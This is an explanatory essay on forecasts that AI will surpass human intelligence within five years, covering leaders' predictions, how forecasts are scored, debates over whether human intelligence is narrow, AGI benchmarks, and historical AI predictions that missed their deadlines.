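# Will AI make human intelligence look narrow within five years? Forecasts of transformative AI and their track record

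## The five-year claim and how a forecast is scored

An AI forecast is a statement about when machines will reach some level of ability, and often about what the economy will look like afterwards. Computer scientists have made such forecasts since the 1950s. Today they also come from company chiefs in interviews, researchers answering surveys, volunteers on forecasting websites and economists with growth models, and some people try to infer them from market prices. Several heads of AI companies now predict, in different words, that within about five years AI will surpass human thinking in almost every field and transform the economy. Counted from December 2026, the five years end in December 2031.

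### What the company leaders say

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, said that "AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years" in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), released on 23 July. He called the figure a guess. By then, he said, "there really won't be anything that AI can't do better than humans", except possibly being human. His deadline is therefore roughly July 2031. He gave no probability beyond the word "may", and no unit for measuring total human intelligence and comparing it with a machine's.

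Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made his well-known forecast for 2030 to the German newspaper Die Welt in September 2025, and Fortune ran the story again in June 2026. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, Altman would be "very surprised" if the decade ended without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". Taken literally, this forecast is easy to satisfy, and a generous judge could say that AI had already done so in 2016. That year AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat a champion with strategies that professionals had not found in centuries of play, as its maker recalls in a Stanford conversation transcribed by McDowell (2026).

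Altman made a bolder claim in 2026. At a summit in India in February, he said OpenAI was "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence" (quoted in New Kerala, 2026). If that was right, he added, more of "the world's intellectual capacity" could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. He had earlier described superintelligence to Die Welt as, roughly, AI that makes scientific discoveries people could not make on their own.

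Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and whose team built AlphaGo, began the year as the cautious one. At Davos in January, an interviewer reminded him that he had forecast a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of the decade. He replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the World Economic Forum transcript. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports his strict definition of AGI, "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can", which includes the creativity of the best scientists and artists. It also quotes him as saying "five to 10 years" that same week. The two forecasts do not fit together well. A range of five to ten years from January 2026 starts in January 2031, but the first forecast gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before then.

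Hassabis has since shortened his forecast. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report from the Shanghai news site known in English as The Paper, he said in April that AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take one, and in October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three years. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the same final range. His window therefore went from 2031–2036 in January to late 2028–late 2029 in October. His predicted date has moved earlier, unlike the familiar forecast that always stays the same number of years away. This shows only how his beliefs have changed, and he could be updating towards a mistake. The latest range, as reported, also comes without a probability.

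### Two assertions with two dates

The five-year claim predicts both that AI will outdo people across almost all thinking and that it will transform the economy. One could happen without the other, and the leaders themselves tend to date them differently, if they date the second at all.

Musk is the clearest case, because his five-year forecast covers only intelligence. He puts the "age of amazing abundance", in which money stops mattering, at 2036. He expects it to take longer because AI is still largely confined to the digital realm, and producing physical goods will take vast numbers of humanoid robots. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster, which the Shanghai report describes as a century of change in a decade. Even on his October dates, a decade of change that begins with AGI would end in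 the late 2030s. Altman told Die Welt he could easily imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the tasks in today's economy "in the not very distant future", but gave no specific date. Of the four, only Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put a five-year date on the economic change. By Kahn's account, he said at Davos that half of white-collar jobs would disappear in that time.

Forecasters use specialist terms to distinguish such targets, with mixed success. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reviews the field's methods and is a useful guide. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and the researchers checked it. Four of these terms matter most.

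Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, however it works. Modellers often quantify this, for example as the economy growing ten times as fast as normal. If the normal rate is 3% a year, growth would rise to 30%, and the economy would double in under three years.

AGI usually means AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and OpenAI's charter defines it similarly. Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks count and how many are "most". Hassabis uses the term for something harder to achieve, since a system could do most paid work without ever producing a new theory in physics.

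Surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey defined it less strictly, as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human, so two results under the same label may not be comparable.

Full automation of labour, another survey term, is reached when machines could carry out every occupation. The definition depends only on what machines could do, although Sarma and colleagues describe it as also requiring deployment in the economy. If only ability counts, full automation should arrive at about the same time as HLMI, because an occupation is made up of tasks. Yet in a 2023 survey, the median dates for the two were 69 years apart. A forecast attributed to "the experts" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which question they answered.

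Musk's threshold is at least as high as HLMI. Altman's claim about 2030 falls well below AGI. Hassabis's threshold covers the whole range of human cognition but does not clearly include physical work, such as fixing a roof, which HLMI does include.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

Forecasters can avoid some of the confusion by specifying which stage they mean. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability comes first, when a system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment follows when people build the ability into widely used products and ways of working. Transformation begins when the effects become measurable at scale, for instance in productivity or the labour market.

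Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last. The RAND report gives the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both could be right. Suppose a laboratory has a system in 2029 that can do most paid work as well as people can. It is expensive to run at first, regulators take years over medicine and law, and firms have to reorganise before they gain much, so employment figures start to shift only in 2046. The two forecasts conflict only if the researcher also predicts that the labour market will follow within a year or two, or if the economist means that no such system will exist.

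How long the gaps last is disputed, and the definitions cannot settle it. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and software can be deployed without rewiring buildings. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI could speed up its own deployment, which electricity could not do.

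Altman now takes the gap seriously. In an August 2026 interview, summarized in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he recalled expecting GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to reshape the software industry quickly. Three years later, he said he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people, including himself. Although he has access to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, he still clicks through his email and copies and pastes as he did twenty years ago. This is one person's anecdote, but it comes from someone with a strong incentive to say that adoption is fast.

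### What it takes to score a forecast

In a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Altman said that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. The singularity has no agreed threshold and no date (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*), so nobody will ever be able to score his statement as wrong.

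To be scored, a forecast needs an event that outsiders can check, a deadline, and a named source or judge to settle doubtful cases. Forecasters call a question with all three resolvable. For the economic half of the five-year claim, one such question is whether US labour productivity will grow by more than 5% in any calendar year from 2027 to 2031, according to the first full-year figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The question specifies the first figure because statisticians revise these numbers, and a revision could change the answer. The figure for 2031 will not appear until 2032, so the question may not be settled until after its deadline.

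The thinking half is harder to define precisely. Sarma and colleagues note that there is no clear-cut way to judge whether a forecast of "reaching AGI" has come true, so forecasting platforms have to use a list of concrete achievements instead. The list covers less than AGI in the full sense and is easier to meet, so the platforms' dates are probably too early for AGI itself.

The forecaster also has to state a probability. With many probabilities on record, an observer can check calibration, which is how closely the stated odds match actual frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. If something given a 70% chance doesn't happen, the forecaster may have been badly wrong, or this may be one of the three cases in ten that were expected not to happen. This is a problem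 for forecasts of AGI, which will arrive once or not at all, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide whether to carry an umbrella on a given day.

The Brier score rewards calibration and boldness together. For each question, take the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the gap: (p − o)². The score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster answers three questions in January and the answers are in by December:

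| Question | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will any AI system pass a named test? | 90% | Yes (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Will a named bank use AI for most customer calls? | 70% | Yes (1) | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| Will productivity growth exceed 3%? | 60% | No (0) | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.46, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.15, comfortably better than 0.25. An enthusiast who gave 100% to all three leaned the right way on the same two questions, but the gaps are 0, 0 and 1, so the score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time.

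Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q, so forecasters do best by announcing what they believe.

Hassabis's January forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade will score 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives in time, so that score alone can't show whether he is a good forecaster. Musk's "may" can't be scored until someone assigns it a probability. At 60%, he would score 0.16 if he is right and 0.36 if he is wrong. At 90%, he would score 0.01 or 0.81. A listener who heard near-certainty and a lawyer who heard mere possibility will therefore grade him very differently in 2031, and both readings will be consistent with the transcript.

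Scoring a forecast at a single deadline also fails to separate errors of timing from errors of direction, a difference that matters to anyone making plans. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance by 2031, 95% by 2036 and 99% by 2046. If AGI arrives in 2033, the penalty on the 2031 question is 0.81, and the average over all three dates is about 0.27. If progress stalls and AGI has still not arrived by 2046, the 2031 penalty is the same, but the average is about 0.90. A government that had started to retrain its workforce by 2031 would have been two years early in the first case, while in the second it would have prepared for something that had still not arrived by 2046. Asking for probabilities at several dates distinguishes the two errors. It also limits the excuse of being merely early, because a forecaster who gave 99% by 2046 can't reasonably use it after that date.

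## What it would mean for human intelligence to look narrow

A judge in 2031 would also have to decide what "narrow" means. A pocket calculator is narrow because it does only arithmetic, although it does arithmetic far better than any person. The word describes range, so AI could beat people at many things without making them look narrow. People may also be narrow already but have never had anything broader to compare themselves with.

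### The case that people are specialists

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that the concept was "complete BS". He said people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him saying of humans at chess, "We suck", and explaining that brains don't have enough memory to search the tree of possible moves as a computer does.

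In February, LeCun and three colleagues set out the argument in full in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They examine two reasons for calling people general. The first is the range of an average educated adult, who can plan, walk, handle small objects and think abstractly. They argue that this range looks less impressive when the same adult has to play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second and better reason is that people can train for almost any task, from plumbing to medicine. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. He shows how far human training can go, yet a program that plays much better than he does is not particularly difficult to write, so he is good at chess only by human standards. They conclude that people are superb at learning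 the kinds of task that evolution prepared them for, and feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Part of this goes back to the AI researcher François Chollet, whose *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system starts with, how much experience it gets and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. Suppose two programs become equally skilled at an unfamiliar game, one after twenty matches and the other after twenty million. On Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent. The definition also includes a scope, so any claim about how intelligent a system is must specify the range of tasks. Chollet accepted that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense but still used it as the standard, which Goldfeder and colleagues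 call a contradiction in terms.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that the brain and today's large AI models are both approximate Turing machines, whose architecture could in principle learn anything computable. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. On the chess example, he said that Carlsen may not play perfectly, but that people invented chess, and the 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

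Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose each problem is to answer yes or no to any pattern of black and white squares. With n squares there are 2ⁿ patterns, so a memory that could hold any possible set of answers needs 2ⁿ bits. If a brain stores, say, 10¹⁵ bits, it can manage at most 49 squares, fewer than the 64 on a chessboard.

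But a data centre with a thousand times as much memory gets only to 59. By this argument, every finite machine is narrow, including any AI that people could build by 2031. Human intelligence was narrow in this sense in 1950 and will be in 2031 whatever happens in between, so the argument isn't evidence for the five-year claim. It also doesn't refute the ordinary use of the word. According to Fast Company (2025), many people in AI and neuroscience object that people count as generalists, especially compared with a calculator, even if they aren't the best at everything.

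Hassabis expects AGI soon, even though he thinks brains are "extremely general". LeCun, who thinks people are narrow, calls predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". According to Fortune, the two men agreed in January that today's language models are not a path to human-level intelligence.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised AI systems to outperform general ones, because a system that uses its capacity on unrelated tasks has less left for the one that matters. They want researchers to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also do tasks that people cannot. If they are right, by 2031 there may be thousands of superhuman specialists, each with a smaller range than a person. Human intelligence would then look narrow only to someone who counts the whole collection as one mind.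 Language models fit this prediction poorly, though. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) discusses, showed a single model, GPT-4, solving new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law.

### Comparing minds without a common scale

In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and the mathematician Terence Tao compare the present moment to the Copernican revolution. Astronomers learned that the Earth is one of countless planets, but people went on caring about it more than the rest. Klowden and Tao suggest that people are now discovering or creating other "planets" of intelligence, comparable to their own in many ways and very different in others. They see no need to argue over which one deserves to be the centre.

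Tao described one such difference on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said that AI systems "excel at breadth and humans excel at depth", as quoted by the summary site StationLM, which makes the two complementary. If he is right, human intelligence is already narrower than AI in one sense, and its depth makes up for that. But AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics, so the claim about depth already looks shaky. Tao also warned in a social-media post against trusting any simple picture of intelligence, because it has too many dimensions.

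The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that intelligence doesn't fit on a single scale from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence, as discussions of AI often assume. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and nobody has a principled way to list them all and decide how much each should count. Someone could build a model that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they write, but an equally plausible model would give a very different number. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, with mistakes that few people would make.

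Even if they are right, "narrower" still means something in some cases. Imagine ten kinds of task, each scored from 0 to 1. A chess program gets 1 for chess and 0 for everything else, and a person gets 0.5 on all ten. The program's overall score equals the share of the total weight given to chess, while the person's is 0.5 under any weighting. The person therefore scores higher unless chess counts for at least as much as the other nine tasks combined, which nobody believes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that chess programs are narrow compared with people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

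If we replace the chess program with an AI that scores 0.9 on six of the tasks and 0.2 on the other four, the AI beats the person by 0.62 to 0.5 when all tasks have equal weight. If each of the four weak tasks counts three times, the AI loses, 0.43 to 0.5. Here the ranking depends on the weights, and so does any claim about which mind is narrower.

The weights stop mattering again if the AI is ahead on all ten tasks. Musk's forecast that AI will be able to do everything better than humans is a claim of this kind, so it makes sense without a common scale, but his forecast that AI may exceed "the sum of human intelligence" needs one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is unlikely to lead on every task, because minds with different architectures will probably keep different strengths. That is a good reason to expect gaps, but a poor basis for predicting how large they will be or how long any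 one of them will last. Developers work on known weaknesses, and as Klowden and Tao note, they can reduce errors through testing and verification without first giving the system anything like human understanding.

### An AGI score out of 100

Other researchers have chosen how to weight different abilities and measured AI on them. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count a system as AGI once its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by giving people many tests and using statistics to find which scores rise and fall together. The theory has three layers: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One version has sixteen broad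 abilities (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical and sensory ones, such as smell, touch and movement, and test AI on ten areas worth ten points each.

| Ability | What it covers, for example | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
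| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning from new experiences and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
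| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the AI systems of 2025 had a narrower overall range of abilities than well-educated people, although the systems were "far smarter on some specific tasks".

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accepts that the theory gives the test a stable core but points out that the total also depends on discretionary choices about how to weight the scores, adapt human tests to machines and combine the results. A system that scored zero on memory storage and full marks on everything else would get 90%, although it could never learn anything lasting from its work. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average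 lets strengths hide failures, and its alternative, which penalises imbalance, gives GPT-5 about 24%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero.

A deeper doubt is whether human tests suit machines at all. People who solve puzzles well tend to have other abilities too, so a short test can reveal a lot about a person, but the same may not hold for machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and no one thinks this settles whether they have general intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* describes how some cognitive scientists urge AI researchers to borrow methods from the study of babies and animals instead. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the problem by testing many abilities separately, but their list of abilities is still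 based on humans.

The 57% is also out of date. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a year later Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the same two models on the project's website. Google DeepMind published a framework in March 2026, also with ten abilities. Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026) propose comparing systems with the spread of human scores, but the profiles they show are hypothetical. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a competition to build the missing tests. Neither framework therefore has an official score for current models, and the 57% is the score of a much weaker system.

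Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, has forecast when the gap will close. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) go through the missing points. On a test of spatial reasoning, for instance, the earlier model GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people average 88.9%. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most such gaps, and models have since reached human level on the ARC puzzles the two cite as a remaining weakness. Memory storage is the exception, because models stop learning when their training ends. Khoja and Hiscott think solving this needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.

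Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will have publicly released a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note he said that newer models had made him more confident in these figures. The threshold is sensible because a system that loses fewer than five points can't have a zero in any area. The forecast also gives dates and probabilities, which makes it more precise than most of what company leaders say. But no one is appointed to decide the score. Hendrycks and colleagues invite anyone to grade a system and publish the result, so a company and its critics could still disagree in 2030 about the same model's score.

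### Jaggedness and the choice of examples

Researchers call a profile like GPT-5's jagged because it is far above most people in some areas and far below them in others. GPT-5 scored 29 of 30 points across general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of 70 across the other seven areas. Performance can also be uneven within a single subject. Klowden and Tao describe AI systems that find the right answer to a complex mathematical problem more reliably than human experts but also produce elementary errors, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime.

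A model's strengths can compensate for its weaknesses, which makes its profile of abilities harder to see. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion". For example, a model with a very large working memory can take in a company's entire code at once and seem to know it as an employee would. But unlike an employee, who remembers last month's decisions, the model has to read everything again. This workaround is expensive and fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience.

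Jaggedness also explains why optimists and sceptics can disagree while both cite real output from the same system. One posts a proof, and the other posts a wrong answer to a question that a child could handle. Neither example is much use as evidence, because both people went looking for one. Suppose one system can do 95% of the tasks in some field and another only 50%. A determined critic will find an embarrassing failure in either, so finding one barely helps to tell the systems apart. Ten tasks drawn at random are much better evidence. The stronger system passes all ten about 60% of the time and the weaker one about 0.1% of the time, so a clean run is about 600 times as likely from the stronger system.

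Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same caution to both camps. They argue that a classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but that people have blind spots too, as optical illusions show. They also argue that it would be just as wrong to infer broad ability from an IQ score. They are right that one odd failure doesn't show a general lack of intelligence, but it can still matter a great deal to an employer, who needs to know how often such failures happen and how much harm they do before letting the system work alone.

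### A fourth displacement

Mao, Bianchi and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, argue in *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution* (2026) that AI challenges the assumption that people stand at the "apex of intelligence". They place it after three earlier revolutions: Copernicus displaced humanity from the centre of the universe, Darwin displaced it from the pinnacle of life, and Freud displaced the conscious ego from control of the mind. In *AI Is Evolving*, two Google executives, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, similarly write of "intelligence geocentrism". They think that AGI may already be here, while people "just keep shifting the goalposts".

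The comparison with earlier displacements describes well how such a change might feel, but it is weak evidence that the change is coming. Those displacements show that people have overrated their own position before, which is a reason to distrust anyone who insists that machines could never match human thought. They don't show that machines will match it, let alone by 2031. The history also gives no clear timetable. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, and the Catholic Church didn't lift its ban on books that taught it until 1822, according to Future of Tuesday's *Copernicus Returns*.

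The metaphors also have different implications. An apex is the top of a ranking, so if people lose it, something else must stand higher. In modern astronomy nothing replaced the Earth at the centre, because the universe has no centre. Klowden and Tao's version, unlike Musk's forecast, is therefore compatible with a 2031 in which AI is everywhere and people still do some kinds of thinking best.

### Three readings that could be tested

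The most demanding reading is that AI beats experts in most fields. To test it, an independent body could pick fifty fields from a standard list of professions and academic disciplines in 2027, before anyone knows where AI will do well. Near the deadline, it would draw 100 recent tasks at random from each field, give them to an AI and to leading specialists, and have other specialists compare the answers without knowing which is which. The AI would win a field if the judges preferred its answer at least 60 times. A system level with the experts would reach 60 by luck less than 3% of the time. Winning forty of the fifty fields would be a fair threshold for "most". Mathematics would count as only one field, however brilliant the AI's results. A perfect AGI score would not show that AI had passed this test, because Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult, not with the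 best surgeon or tax lawyer.

Human intelligence could also look narrow if AI does kinds of thinking that people cannot follow. Reasoning that is only too fast or too long for people to check would not qualify. Mathematicians could not practically check the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem by hand, but they understood what the computer was doing. Klowden and Tao worry instead about "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal check but give the reader little insight into why the result is true. A test would start with AI results known to be correct, because a proof checker has accepted the argument or a device built to the design works. Specialists would study the AI's best explanation for a year, then predict what happens when someone changes the problem slightly. If they did no better than before they started, but did well after the same exercise with human work of similar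 difficulty, the AI's thinking would be beyond them in a meaningful sense. If they usually caught up within the year, AI would be ahead of people but still intelligible to them.

A third possibility is that people come to describe their own minds as narrow. This would be a change in opinion, which may not match what machines can do. Clever marketing could persuade people that their minds are narrow before any AI is capable enough to justify that view. The opposite has already happened with chess. People once treated skill at the game as a good measure of intelligence, but when engines beat the grandmasters, they mostly stopped using that measure and didn't think less of their own intelligence.

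A lasting shift in repeated surveys with identical wording would count here, such as a change in the share of people who say that a human being can learn to understand anything, or who describe human thought as one kind among several. Changes in how psychology textbooks define general intelligence would be harder to dismiss as a passing mood. The first survey has to take place soon, because people who have changed their minds by 2031 may not accurately remember what they thought in 2026.

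## Dated predictions from the 1950s to 2020

Nobody can score the forecasts for 2031 yet, but many older predictions about thinking machines have reached their deadlines. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, made one of the first in 1950. He expected that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute typed conversation. Language models passed that mark in experiments in 2023 and 2024, more than twenty years later than he predicted. His forecast included a number and a test, which many later ones lacked.

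### Chess in ten years, any work in twenty

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell, a fellow founder of AI research. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their four predictions for the next ten years. The first was that "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it. The second and third were that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" and write music that critics found to have "considerable aesthetic value". The fourth was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them.

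The deadline was 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so chess took forty years instead of ten. An automated prover first settled a well-known open problem, the Robbins conjecture in algebra, in 1996. The music prediction has no clear outcome because nobody said which critics would decide. Simon mentioned that a computer in Illinois was already composing music and that a competent judge had found it interesting, which on a lenient reading nearly met the prediction.

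He had little other evidence. One program could tell the letter A from the letter O, another found proofs in logic, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several knew the rudiments of chess. He had no evidence about getting from those rudiments to the world championship.

Simon stood by all four predictions. In an email exchange about the chess prediction, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He could fairly claim to have been right about the direction. But he stated the chess prediction without any hedge, and it had not come true by its deadline, so it gets the worst possible Brier score.

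Simon's best-known forecast is from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who collected many early predictions for the funder Open Philanthropy, thinks people often exaggerate this one. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve rough ground, face-to-face service or unfamiliar problems. He based this on comparative advantage, the economic principle that a worker who is worse at everything is still worth employing on the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that the essay's predictions about the workplace of 1985 "hold up remarkably well".

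The context shows that Simon wasn't forecasting mass unemployment. But his prediction was still wrong, because it was about what machines would be able to do, and in 1980 they couldn't do most human work at any price.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, revised his forecasts over time. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives 1972 to 1989. Muehlhauser found that in 1962 Good predicted machines that could take over the hardest problems in science by 1978. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his expected wait had grown from 16 years to about 24.

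### The quotation in Life

Perhaps the most notorious AI forecast of the period is a quotation that may not be genuine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "three to eight years". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would reach genius level within months. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this a little wishful and that many of them gave fifteen years instead. Both deadlines had passed by 1985.

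Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997 he called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place. Muehlhauser adds that the article misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, and calls Turing "Ronald".

Minsky's beliefs in 1970 are harder to establish. He later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who put the wait at between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could find no record of him saying so before 1981. Long afterwards, in an interview for the oral-history site Web of Stories, Minsky also recalled advising the director of *2001: A Space Odyssey* that computers of that year would speak well but hardly understand what they said. But Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, remembers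 that a former associate warned him in 1993 about Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and said that a journalist shouldn't use a remark unless Minsky repeated it three times.

A careful tally should leave out the Life quotation. The omission makes little difference, because Minsky had already written in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is about thirty years, and the problem had not been substantially solved by 1997.

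### Radiologists and robotaxis

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He allowed that it might take ten. Hinton had helped to develop neural networks, which were already good at recognising images, and he knew far more about his subject than Simon could have known in 1957. By 2021 deep-learning systems matched specialists on some narrow tasks, such as finding one disease in one kind of scan, but none could do a radiologist's whole job, and hospitals kept hiring radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

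Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was worse than his forecast. Radiologists also carry out procedures, talk to other doctors and help decide which scan a patient needs, so hospitals could still be short of radiologists even if software read images better than they do. Training takes years, so a medical school that followed the advice would have had no new radiologists to offer in the 2020s.

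Missed predictions about self-driving cars take up much of Elon Musk's entry in Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a list from August 2026. He promised a coast-to-coast drive without human help for 2017. In April 2019 he said Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis on the road" the following year, but it had none at the end of 2020. Waymo, a sister company of Google, did open a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area and with far fewer than a million cars.

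In July 2020 Musk made a broader claim, telling the New York Times that AI was on its way to being "vastly smarter than humans" and that the time frame was "less than five years from now". That prediction clearly failed. GPT-5, released a month after the deadline, still fell well short of an educated adult on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Musk also said things would then get "unstable or weird", which a generous judge could say of 2025 but which is too vague to score. In July 2026 his horizon was still about five years, but he was now predicting that AI would exceed the whole of humanity.

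### Limits that machines later passed

Sceptics have been wrong too, usually without giving a date. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy. He argued that programs made of explicit rules would soon stall, because people understand ambiguous sentences through context and recognise objects without following such rules. AI researchers mostly ignored him or misstated his case. Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers before he read the report, but afterwards thought Dreyfus had been largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons.

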